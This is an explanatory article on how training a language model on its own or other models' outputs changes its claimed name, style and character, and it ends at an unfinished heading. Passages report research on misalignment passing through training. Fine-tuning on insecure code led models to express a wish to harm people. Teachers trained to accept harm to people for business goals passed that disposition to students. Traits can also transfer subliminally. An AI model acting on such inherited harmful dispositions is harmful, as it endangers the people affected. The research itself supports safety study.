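# Training a language model on its own answers or on another model's: effects on its name, style and character

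## Teachers, students and what counts as a model's identity

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the open-weight Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba all write their answers this way, one token at a time. Developers now train such models partly on synthetic data, which is text written by language models. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on training methods, synthetic data became useful for turning models into assistants only when models as capable as GPT-4 could write and judge it. Developers now need it to build the leading models.

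Self-generated data is text from the model being trained or from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Other-model data is text from a different model, built by the same developer or a competitor. Either can change what people loosely call a model's identity, and researchers call an unintended change of this kind persona drift. For example, a model trained on a rival's answers may identify itself by the rival's name. Repeated training on model output also risks model collapse, a loss of variety and rare content.

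### How developers build an assistant

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model continues documents and has no settled role. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares it to an author. Predicting a speech or a forum thread requires some representation of the person speaking or writing, so the model learns to write in the voices of many different characters, including AI systems that appear in the documents.

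Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts with a good answer to each and trains the model to predict those answers token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts and the developer rewards the better ones. Both methods can change all the weights. To save computing resources, developers can use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on.

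Marks and colleagues argue that post-training selects one character from the base model's repertoire and refines it. On their account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, and training makes the assistant more like that character. They point to experiments in which fine-tuning on insecure computer code led models to express a wish to harm people, although the code mentioned no such wish. If the account is right, training on a thousand ordinary answers in another model's manner could also change who the assistant appears to be. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

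A system prompt is text that a developer or operator places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it can change the name the model gives. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* (2026), a study of seven Chinese and Western models, tested one-line prompts of the form "You are Claude". In 29 of 38 pairings of a model with a name other than its own, the model accepted the name in at least nine out of ten runs. Tests of how training affected a model's name therefore need an empty system prompt.

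Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or next-token probabilities of another, the teacher. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) gives a simple case in which the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on the written reasoning of its R1 model.

### Name, style and character

An identity claim is the name or maker a model gives when someone asks what it is. Researchers measure it by asking the model a fixed set of questions many times and counting the answers.

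Style is the wording, formatting and tone that can mark a text as one model's work. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written each answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Shuffling the words of each answer barely lowered accuracy, so much of what distinguishes the models is which words each one uses most. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the answers, which suggests that some of the difference lies in the content. Models from the same family are harder to tell apart, and accuracy was 59.8% across four sizes of Qwen2.5.

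Character is the set of values, dispositions and conduct that a model shows across situations. No single question reveals it, so researchers look at whether a model lies when lying would be to its advantage, what it refuses to do, or which side it takes on a disputed matter.

A model can take on its teacher's name without adopting its political views. In *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, Zhong (2026) fine-tuned a large Qwen model on 1,000 everyday answers from Claude Sonnet 4, after removing any that mentioned a model or an AI company. The tuned Qwen then identified as Claude in 40.3% of samples. A control, the same Qwen trained on human answers to the same prompts, did so in 4.0%. On politically sensitive questions about China, however, the tuned model kept Qwen's positions. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five samples, while Claude Sonnet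 4 called the island's status "complex and contested". Zhong ran each set-up once and tested a narrow part of character, so it remains unclear how often a model adopts the name but not the views.

A model can also use another model's name without sharing its style. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, called itself Claude in four of ten runs with no system prompt. But phrases like "I want to be direct with you" opened 88% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's honest answers in one set of test scenarios and appeared in only 11% of Kimi's. The researchers picked these phrases by hand, so the comparison is exploratory.

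### Who writes the text, and who scores it

The phrase "training on its own answers" specifies which model wrote the training text, but not what determines how the student changes in response to it. A student can write all of its training text and still become more like another model.

A language model predicts each token from the prompt and the answer so far (the prefix), so whoever writes the training answers determines which prefixes the student learns from. When another model wrote them, the student trains on prefixes it might never produce and gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace this concern to older work on imitation learning, where a small error rate ε on the expert's own path could, in the worst case, lead to a total error on the order of εT² over T steps.

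Researchers call training on-policy when the current version of the student writes the text it trains on, and off-policy when the text comes from anywhere else. Song and Zheng count a student's own older samples as off-policy, because its weights have changed since it wrote them. If a developer samples 10,000 answers from a model and then fine-tunes the model on them, the training is off-policy after the first few updates, even though the data is self-generated.

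The direction in which training moves a model depends on how the text is scored. Plain fine-tuning has no separate scorer and treats every token in the text as correct. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, the teacher assigns probabilities at each point in it, and training moves the student toward those probabilities. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a write-up from the American AI company Thinking Machines, compares fine-tuning on a teacher's answers to watching a chess grandmaster play, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of one's own moves. It compares reinforcement learning to playing alone and learning only whether one won.

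| Method | Who writes the answers | Who scores them | On- or off-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on own samples | The student, or an earlier checkpoint of it | No separate scorer; every token counts as correct | Off-policy once the weights have moved |
| Fine-tuning on another model's samples | The other model | No separate scorer; every token counts as correct | Off-policy |
| On-policy distillation from another model | The student, during training | The other model | On-policy |
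| On-policy distillation from an earlier checkpoint | The student, during training | The earlier checkpoint | On-policy |
| Self-distillation with extra context | Usually the student, during training | The same model, with extra text in its prompt | Usually on-policy |

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, put the writer and the scorer into one formula for distillation:

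$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}\left[\frac{1}{L_y}\sum_{n=1}^{L_y} D\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\big)\right]$$

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer of L_y tokens, and D measures how far the student's next-token probabilities, π_S, are from the teacher's, π_T. The writer of the answer is ρ. Distillation is off-policy if ρ is the teacher and on-policy if ρ is the student. The same teacher π_T can score the answers in both cases.

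The formula also explains why self-distillation needs extra context. If teacher and student have the same weights and see the same text, their probabilities agree, D is zero and the student learns nothing. The developer therefore adds context to the teacher's prompt that the student doesn't see. In the notation of *iSDFT* (2026), the teacher predicts from the prompt, the student's prefix and a demonstration c, while the student predicts from the prompt and prefix alone. Hugging Face reports that Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, gives the teacher a hint describing the behaviour it wants and trains the model to behave that way without the hint. The results depend a good deal on the choice of context. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) tested teaching a model new facts, and the student reached 89% accuracy when the teacher's prompt contained both the source article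 and a worked answer, but did worse when it contained only one of them.

An earlier checkpoint can serve as the teacher without extra context because its weights differ from the student's. Thinking Machines used one to restore instruction-following that later fine-tuning had damaged.

Some teachers fall between the student's own model and a different one. According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek-V4's developers trained several specialist models and then distilled them into a single student. In this year's reports, such teachers are usually checkpoints of the student's own base model, each given further training in one field that the student has not had.

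Access to the teacher also limits the choice. A company that sells a closed model through an API typically returns text but not next-token probabilities. An outsider can fine-tune on that text, but cannot do the token-by-token scoring that standard on-policy distillation requires.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it comes in two directions. Write T(v) and S(v) for the probabilities that teacher and student give to an option v:

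$$\text{Forward KL}=\sum_v T(v)\,\ln\frac{T(v)}{S(v)}\qquad\qquad \text{Reverse KL}=\sum_v S(v)\,\ln\frac{S(v)}{T(v)}$$

Forward KL and reverse KL are both zero when the teacher's and student's probabilities match. Forward KL weights each disagreement by the teacher's probability for that option, and reverse KL weights it by the student's. Both are measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms.

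Suppose a teacher opens half its answers with a greeting and the other half with a plain statement. The student greets 99% of the time. Then

$$\text{Forward KL}=0.50\ln\frac{0.50}{0.99}+0.50\ln\frac{0.50}{0.01}\approx 1.61\ \text{nats}$$

$$\text{Reverse KL}=0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.50}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.50}\approx 0.64\ \text{nats}$$

Forward KL penalises the student more than reverse KL does for missing the teacher's second habit, and the difference in the training update is even larger. Piskorz and colleagues derive how strongly each loss pushes on a logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. With these numbers, the upward push on the plain opening's logit is 0.49 under forward KL and about 0.045 under reverse KL. Reverse KL gives that opening little weight because the student hardly ever uses it.

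Swapping the two models' numbers also swaps the penalties. If the student greets half the time and the teacher greets 99% of the time, forward KL is 0.64 nats and reverse KL is 1.61. Reverse KL therefore penalizes habits that the student has and the teacher lacks more heavily than forward KL does. A mode is a cluster of likely outputs, and researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking.

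Fine-tuning on a teacher's samples amounts to minimising forward KL, while on-policy distillation, where the student writes the training text, often uses reverse KL. The direction of the KL therefore tends to change with which model writes the text. Piskorz and colleagues varied the two separately. In one test, they told the teacher to reason in Spanish and measured how often the student later answered in Spanish. The student largely kept to English when it wrote the text and the loss was reverse KL. Under every other combination, it adopted Spanish almost completely. They suggest that a teacher given a half-finished English answer still assigns a fair probability to English continuations, and reverse KL lets the student keep producing those. Their students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and choice of language is a much coarser habit than phrasing.

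### The open chat models of 2023

Fine-tuning on another model's text became popular in 2023, when open chat models such as Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala were trained on answers from ChatGPT and other OpenAI models. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, built imitations of ChatGPT and found that they copied its style far better than its accuracy. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation trained on the most data also used a list 81% of the time, and a second answer from ChatGPT did so 83% of the time. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on a test of factual questions, the training lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The imitations also took on some of ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text than the models they started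 from.

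## Training on another model's answers: how its name comes across

A student can take on its teacher's name as well as its style, even when the name appears nowhere in the training text. Ziqian Zhong showed this in July 2026 with 19 students, including the Qwen model that called itself Claude but kept Qwen's position on Taiwan.

### One thousand everyday answers

Zhong started from No Robots, a public collection of everyday prompts with answers written by people. After leaving out prompts with system messages and the chatbot role-play category, Zhong collected new answers from six teachers: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek-V3. Zhong then used a keyword filter to drop every row whose prompt or answer contained information about AI or a model's identity. The filter removed about 1.2% of rows, mostly because of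 their prompts. The first 1,000 remaining rows from each teacher formed a training set, and the original human answers served as the control.

Zhong trained each student for one pass over one training set, using a small LoRA adapter. At 64 examples per update, a pass takes only 16 updates. Zhong then asked each student 22 questions about its name or maker, some of them casual, such as "who do you work for lol". Zhong put each question to the student eight times, with no system prompt. GPT-4.1-mini sorted each student's 176 answers by the model family they named.

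The clearest figures come from OLMo-3-32B, a base model whose pre-training text anyone can inspect. Before any tuning, it claimed to be GPT in 25.6% of samples. This rose to 45.5% after training on human answers, or 70.5% after training on GPT-4o's answers instead. The change was larger for Claude, which the model claimed to be in 2.8% of samples after training on human answers, 52.8% after Sonnet 4's answers and 54.0% after Sonnet 5's. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect on OLMo's claims.

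Training on the control answers, which were written by humans and had nothing to do with GPT, still raised OLMo's claims to be GPT by 20 points. OLMo named some AI model more often after this training (62.5% of samples, up from 50.0%), and a larger share of those answers named GPT. Training on GPT-4o's answers raised GPT claims by 45 points, so only the 25-point difference can be attributed to who wrote the answers. Zhong used this difference to measure transfer throughout.

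Each student's 176 answers are not 176 independent observations, because a model that gives a name once in reply to a question will often give it again. In the worst case, all eight answers to a question agree, and each student provides only 22 independent observations. The standard error of the GPT-4o effect, treating the two tuned models as separate samples, would then be about 14 points, which puts the 25-point effect less than two standard errors from zero. If the answers were fully independent, the standard error would be about 5 points. The 50-point Claude effect is more than four standard errors from zero even in the worst case. Zhong trained each student only once per training set, so these calculations don't cover variation between training runs.

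### Which students take the name

Zhong ran the same test on nine base models and found more transfer in those with more recent training text. Training on GPT-4o's answers made every base model significantly more likely to claim to be GPT, except Pythia, whose training text predates ChatGPT. Claude's answers had a significant effect only on OLMo-3 and later models, and Gemini's only on Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. Size seems to matter too, since OLMo-3-32B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B showed more transfer from GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 than smaller models in the same families. But the nine models come from different developers and differ in many ways besides date and size, so the trend is only suggestive.

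Results varied much more across ten instruction-tuned models. Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly changed. The only change in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, was that it claimed to be GPT more often, and a model called Inkling changed only when trained on Gemini's answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 and the large Qwen3.5-397B-A17B changed the most across the teachers. Post-training probably explains much of this variation, because the base versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B changed far more than their instruction-tuned versions. Developers often train an assistant explicitly on its own name, and 16 updates on everyday answers may not be enough to displace it.

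The students mostly gave the wrong version of Claude. After training on Sonnet 4's answers, the large Qwen called itself Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older and more widely discussed model. Across all the transcripts, only 13 answers named Claude 4, and 12 of them came from that Qwen, which identified itself as Claude a total of 115 times. If the training answers conveyed the teacher's exact name, the students should have got the version right more often. The errors suggest that the name comes from what the student had already learned about Claude.

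### From a style to a name

Zhong's explanation depends on what the student read in pre-training. It runs as follows:

1. The pre-training text contains many conversations with AI systems, along with articles and forum posts that quote them. Often the system's name stands close to its words.
2. By predicting this text, the base model learns that a certain way of answering tends to go with a certain name.
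3. Fine-tuning on Claude's answers, with the name removed, makes that way of answering more probable whenever the assistant speaks.
4. When a user then asks who the assistant is, the most probable continuation is the name that went with that way of answering in pre-training.

Zhong counted model names in several public pre-training collections. The one for OLMo-3 contains 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT and 65,831 of DeepSeek, which fits with DeepSeek-V3's answers having little effect on OLMo. Counts for Claude and Gemini are less reliable because some matches are about paintings or galaxies. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 generally transferred their names less than GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 did. Zhong suggests this is because their writing has moved away from the ChatGPT and Claude 3.5 styles that dominate the collections. However, Sonnet 5 transferred its name to OLMo as well as Sonnet 4 did.

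This is an application of the persona selection model, the name Marks and colleagues give to their account of an assistant as one character from a base model's repertoire. The formal version starts from the probabilities that pre-training gives to the possible characters and updates them with each training pair, a prompt x with an answer y. Written as Bayes' rule, for a character c and N training pairs D:

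$$P(c\mid D)\;\propto\;P(c)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(y_i\mid x_i,c)$$

Even a faint style could be enough, because the evidence from each answer multiplies. Untuned OLMo claimed to be GPT about 6.4 times as often as Claude, so the starting odds can be taken as 6.4 to 1 in GPT's favour. If each of Sonnet 4's answers is just 1% more probable from a Claude-like speaker than from a GPT-like one, a thousand answers multiply the odds in Claude's favour by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. The final odds then favour Claude by more than 3,000 to 1. Real fine-tuning is far less decisive, and OLMo ended at 52.8%, because sixteen small updates only push the model in the direction that Bayes' rule indicates.

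Other experiments show similar inferences. Marks and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and gave the number of American states as 38. Old bird names are evidence of when a speaker lived, much as Claude's phrasing is evidence of which assistant is speaking. A name can also affect how a model writes. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

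Marks and colleagues cite work on GPT-4o in which fine-tuning on bad behaviour strengthened an internal "toxic persona" feature. The same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. Zhong measured only what the student models wrote, so it is still a guess that they have an equivalent feature for "Claude".

### Can text identify its author?

The mechanism works only if ordinary answers carry enough information to identify the model that wrote them. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested this on eight models from different families. Their classifier identified the right model from one answer 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy was still 56% after they had a language model paraphrase every answer, then cut words from the beginning and end and removed all formatting, punctuation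 and capital letters. Features such as length and layout lost most of their value, with accuracy from these features alone falling from 52% to 23%. Accuracy from word choice alone fell from 80% to 54%.

Modarres and colleagues identified the author 95% of the time when the prompt asked for arguments or advice, but only 36% of the time for rewriting a given text and 39% for combining given sources, because these tasks leave the writer fewer choices. If a developer must train on a rival's answers, the student model might therefore pick up less of the rival's style from rewriting tasks than from advice. Zhong did not vary the type of prompt, so it is unclear whether the student would also be less likely to take the rival's name.

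Telling a model to write differently doesn't remove the traces that identify it. Sun and colleagues asked four open models for plain text without lists or bold type, and their classifier still identified which model wrote the text 91.4% of the time.

A model trained on another model's answers inherits recognizable traces of that model's style. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. When they trained Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. In these tests, style depended more on which model wrote the fine-tuning data than on which base model was trained on it.

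Students pick up some of their teacher's grammar. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers reduced each answer to sequences of parts of speech, such as determiner–adjective–noun–verb, and used these to identify a student's teacher. On commonsense questions, this method was 67% accurate, compared with 48% for word sequences. On a set of general instructions, word sequences did slightly better.

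These grammatical habits can also outlast later training. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve public models descended from distillations of DeepSeek-R1, ten of which had since gone through reinforcement learning or self-play with no new R1 answers. Its method identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve from their current answers alone. A developer who trains a student to stop giving its teacher's name may therefore leave much of the teacher's style in place.

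A classifier's success shows that the information is in the text, but the student model must also use it. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports that post-trained models can recognise their own outputs from a sentence or two out of context. This is closer to what the mechanism requires, though a model's ability to recognise its own text is easier to explain than an ability to name the author of another model's text.

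Zhong tested the role of style more directly by having GPT-4.1-mini rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in unformatted, broken "caveman" English. A list of Brazilian places, for example, became "Brazil have Rio de Janeiro." Zhong trained three instruction-tuned students on these rewrites, choosing those that had responded most to the original answers. Nearly all the transfer disappeared in two of them. The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept 28 of its original 66 points, which suggests that it also responded to the answers' content.

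However, the caveman test both removed Claude's style and replaced Claude with GPT-4.1-mini as the model choosing the words, so either change could have caused the drop in transfer. Separating their effects required a test that kept the same author and changed only the style.

### When teachers imitated one another

In a follow-up experiment in August 2026, researchers asked each of three teachers, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write like a rival. They used two methods. In one, they named the model to imitate and told the teacher not to mention it. In the other, they showed the teacher three answers from an unnamed assistant and asked it to answer as that assistant would. The students were DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Six pairings of teacher and imitated model, two methods and three students made 36 fine-tunes. The prompts, LoRA settings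 and identity questions closely followed Zhong's.

To check how good the imitations were, the researchers also trained a classifier on the three teachers' normal answers. It identified which teacher had written a new answer 82.1% of the time. They applied it to the imitations and then to the tuned students' answers to 100 neutral prompts. The table gives average changes relative to training on the same teacher's normal answers.

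| What changed | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Teachers' writing, toward the imitated model | +13.7 |
| Students' writing, toward the imitated model | +10.6 |
| Students' claims to be the imitated model | +0.3 |
| Students' claims to be the real author | +0.6 |

A student trained on Gemini's imitation of GPT wrote a little more like GPT but was no more likely to say it was GPT. The students' writing moved more than three quarters as far as their teachers' did, while the change in how often they claimed to be the imitated model had a 95% confidence interval of −1.6 to +2.2 points. They claimed to be the model that had actually written the answers 17.7 points more often than students trained on human answers, about the same as the 17.1 points after training on normal answers.

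The students whose writing moved furthest toward the imitated model were no more likely to adopt its name. This rules out the simplest style explanation, that a student claims to be Claude more often the more its training text reads like Claude. The researchers repeated the strongest case, Gemini imitating GPT from examples, with two more training seeds. Across the three seeds and three students, writing moved 30.5 points toward GPT, while claims to be GPT fell by 2.5 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

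A broader style explanation could still be right, because the imitations were incomplete. In 35 of the 36 students, the classifier still gave the real author more weight than any other model. If imitation cut Claude's advantage in the calculation above from 1% per answer to 0.5%, a thousand answers would still leave the odds at about 23 to 1 for Claude. On this view, partial imitation weakens the evidence about the author without reversing it, and the name should change only when the imitation is good enough to make the rival the more probable speaker. But students' claims should then have weakened at least slightly as the evidence did, and on average they didn't, so the calculation doesn't settle the matter.

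The researchers suggest that the model that actually wrote the answers leaves a subtler trace in them, which remains even when it imitates another model and which leads the student to claim its name. They did not identify this trace, and it need not be stylistic. It could lie in which facts a model includes or how it approaches a request. Their results fit better with at least two partly separate signals than with one, where one signal affects the student's wording and another affects the name it claims.

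Another result weakly supports this. When the researchers told teachers to answer as themselves, students trained on those answers claimed the teacher's name 5.9 points more often than students trained on the teachers' normal answers. The classifier rated the two kinds of answers as equally typical of the teacher. But the confidence interval for the difference in name claims included zero, so the experiment needs repeating.

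DeepSeek-V3.1 was again the exception. When Gemini was given Claude's name and imitated Claude, DeepSeek's claims about which model it was shifted 28.4 points from Gemini toward Claude. The shift was only 15.9 points when Gemini worked from examples, even though that method moved DeepSeek's writing further. DeepSeek was also the student that kept much of its tendency to call itself Claude in Zhong's caveman test. It may respond to how Claude handles a request as well as to how Claude words the answer.

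The two experiments mostly agree where they overlap. The sizes of their effects correlated at 0.825 across nine pairings of teacher and student, but they disagree sharply on one pairing. Zhong found that training the base Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on GPT-4o's answers made it claim to be GPT more often. In the follow-up, it made that claim 25 points less often than after training on human answers, and claimed to be Qwen more often. The follow-up's researchers had no explanation for the difference. They used a different model to judge the answers, and this result, like nearly all their others, rests on one training seed, so a single teacher–student figure from either experiment is weak evidence.

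### A name without the views

The version of the large Qwen that took Claude's name after fine-tuning differed from Claude in its answers on sensitive Chinese topics, though it might be expected to share Claude's opinions if training selects a character. Zhong asked each fine-tuned version 20 questions on these topics, including the one about Taiwan, five times each. A judge labelled every answer as asserting the Chinese government's position, criticising it, giving both sides or refusing. Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o almost never asserted the government's position, while every fine-tuned Qwen, including the one that had taken Claude's name, did so significantly more often.

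This is consistent with the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues say that the assistant need not be one coherent character across all contexts, and that training produces a distribution over characters, which the conversation narrows further. Qwen might therefore express positions its developers trained into it when asked about Taiwan, but call itself Claude when asked its name. However, an account this flexible would also fit the opposite result, so the test is only weak evidence for or against it.

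A student can pick up its teacher's conduct under other conditions. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of a Qwen3-32B teacher, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a business goal and one less willing. Both answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen trained smaller students from three model families on only the correct answers, then tested them on workplace scenarios with a stated risk to people. A Qwen2.5-7B student avoided the harmful option 58.7% of the time after training on the cautious teacher's answers and 31.0% after training on the less cautious teacher's. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. The gap remained when another model had rewritten the answers. With a Mistral teacher, the effect was weaker, and almost absent in Granite.

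The two experiments differ in ways that could account for their results. Tang and Yen deliberately trained their teachers toward opposite dispositions, drew on a pool of 16,364 questions instead of 1,000 prompts, and measured a choice that their students' developers may not have trained for specifically. Zhong tested positions on which Qwen already gave firm answers. For someone checking a student, the practical lesson is to test conduct separately. A wrong name is no proof that the teacher's values came with it, and a correct name doesn't show that the student's own values are intact. (Cases where a trait passes through text with no visible connection to it, known as subliminal learning, are harder still to check.)

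### The student's own name, and the missing comparison

The follow-up also measured how often students gave their own names. Before tuning, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so very consistently. Training on human answers reduced this considerably, while training on another model's answers reduced it less. Qwen gave its own name more often after training on another model's answers than it did before tuning or after training on human answers.

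The persona selection model offers a possible explanation. Human-written answers are evidence that the speaker is a person, or at least not a typical assistant, so they would also be evidence against every AI name the student might give. Another model's answers are evidence against the student's own name but still suggest that the speaker is an AI assistant. OLMo fits this explanation less well, because training on human answers made it name an AI model more often. But OLMo was a base model with no settled name before this training, which may mainly have taught it to answer questions as an assistant.

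This finding complicates the use of human answers as a baseline. Suppose a student claims to be GPT in 90% of samples before training, 50% after training on human answers, and 80% after training on GPT-4o's answers. The usual method subtracts the human-answer rate from the GPT-4o rate and gives a transfer of 30 points, even though training on GPT-4o's answers lowered the rate by 10. This is a problem for GPT-OSS, which shares the name GPT with its teacher. The follow-up's main comparisons therefore use students trained on the same teacher's normal answers. Repeats of the test should report the untuned model's rate alongside both tuned rates.

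Neither experiment trained a student on answers it had written itself. The closest cases used a teacher and student from the same developer. Zhong trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers from DeepSeek-V3, and both experiments trained GPT-OSS on answers from GPT-4o. These still count as training on another model's answers, because the teacher and student have different weights and went through different post-training. The teacher and student also share a family name, so counting how often the student claims to be GPT or DeepSeek can't show whether it kept its own name or took its teacher's.

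A proper comparison would take little extra work. Each student would answer the same 1,000 prompts, the answers would go through the same filter, and a fresh copy of the student would train on them for the same 16 updates. If training on its own answers preserved the student's name better than training on a rival model's, that would show a benefit from self-generated data in particular. If both preserved it equally well, the advantage over human answers would seem to come from AI-written text in general.

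## Working out why a released model gives another model's name

Zhong knew which model had written every training answer. Outsiders rarely know this about a released model, because few developers publish their training data. When such a model calls itself ChatGPT or Claude, outsiders have to infer the cause from its answers.

### How common wrong names are

In March 2026, a researcher sent 32 short prompts to each of 102 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The prompts included greetings, questions such as "What is your name?" and Chinese versions of these. With repeats, each model received 56 requests, all without a system prompt. According to the survey's summary, 36 models named a different model at least once, but its detailed results give 38. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77% of its requests, Kimi K2.5 in 39% and DeepSeek V3 in 16%.

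A later survey asked 190 models eight questions in eight languages, five times each, which gave 320 answers per model. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once. If a model gives a wrong name 0.5% of the time and its answers are independent, the chance of at least one wrong name is about 24% in 56 answers and about 80% in 320. The higher figure in the second survey therefore doesn't show that the problem had spread. Across all models, about 8% of answers gave a wrong name, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers, so a minority of models produced most of the errors.

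Both surveys tried to exclude hidden system prompts, which a provider can add even when the user sends none. In the second survey, the researcher sent each provider the word "hi" and checked how many tokens the model received. A count above ten suggested hidden text. This check left 180 of the 238 models on OpenRouter, and the researcher ran ten more open-weight models separately. The March survey left out 25 models for the same reason, including GPT-OSS and several from the Chinese company MiniMax.

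The second survey also asked models "Are you X?" about ten real models and three invented ones (Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt). The invented names show how readily a model agrees to any name. Among the real names, models agreed most often to being Qwen, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost none agreed to being Mistral or Llama, so they weren't simply agreeing with whatever the user suggested.

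Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found that seven of 27 models gave another model's name. They attributed this to hallucination because the confused models' outputs differed from those of other models. That difference is good evidence that a model is not a relabelled copy, but it doesn't rule out training on another model's answers, because a model trained that way can also differ from its teacher.

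### Four possible causes

The developer may have trained the model on the other model's answers. Or the pre-training text may contain so much by and about the other model that its name becomes the default for an AI assistant. The developer may also have trained the model on too few examples of its own name. Or the company serving the model may have added hidden text to the prompt or sent the request to a different model.

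These causes can combine. Weak identity training doesn't supply a particular wrong name, but it leaves room for one that the model learned elsewhere.

| Cause | Pattern to expect | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | One wrong name, much more common after post-training | Compare the base and post-trained versions |
| AI text in pre-training | A widely discussed name, already present in the base model | Test the base model and unrelated models of the same age |
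| Weak identity training | Errors in some languages or phrasings but not others | Vary the language and wording |
| Serving provider | Different results between providers, or a sudden change | Run the weights independently |

Consistently giving the same wrong name is better evidence of distillation than giving many different names. Perceptron Mk1, for example, seems to have no settled identity. It gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers in the larger survey, but it used more than a dozen names, and the most common made up less than half of the errors.

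Even a stable name is strong evidence of distillation only if models that didn't train on the suspected teacher's answers give it much less often. Suppose 60% of models distilled from ChatGPT call themselves ChatGPT, and so do 40% of other models. Seeing the name then multiplies the odds that a model was distilled from ChatGPT by only 1.5.

### ChatGPT as the default name

OLMo shows that a model can have a stable wrong name without an undisclosed teacher model. In the larger survey, when its instruction-tuned versions gave a wrong name, it was consistently ChatGPT. The OLMo-3 base model in Zhong's *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* already favoured the name GPT before any fine-tuning, so the pre-training text is enough to explain much of this pattern.

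OLMo's developers also used other models' answers in post-training. Nathan Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) lists Olmo 3 as using OpenThoughts, a public collection of reasoning examples written by teacher models. Those answers may have made the model more or less likely to give another model's name. Because OLMo's training data is public, a researcher could train the model without them and measure the difference. The serving provider is an unlikely cause, since Zhong saw the same name when fine-tuning the model directly.

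DeepSeek V3 is harder to judge. Early users noticed that it called itself ChatGPT, and one of its reasoning traces in the March survey read "As ChatGPT, I should respond accordingly." US officials and companies had other reasons to suspect distillation. White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to China-US Focus' *The Identity Crisis* (2026). OpenAI made a similar accusation in a memo to US lawmakers, according to Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026).

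The name is weak evidence for these accusations because OLMo gives the same one. DeepSeek models in the larger survey also gave different names in different languages. One called itself ChatGPT in Russian, and another called itself Gemini in Japanese. Weak identity training probably played a part. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave its own name very consistently in the follow-up to Zhong's experiment, while V3.2 Speciale had the highest error rate in the March survey. The two models probably share much of their data, so such a large difference may come from how DeepSeek taught each one its name.

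### Claude's wrong names in Chinese

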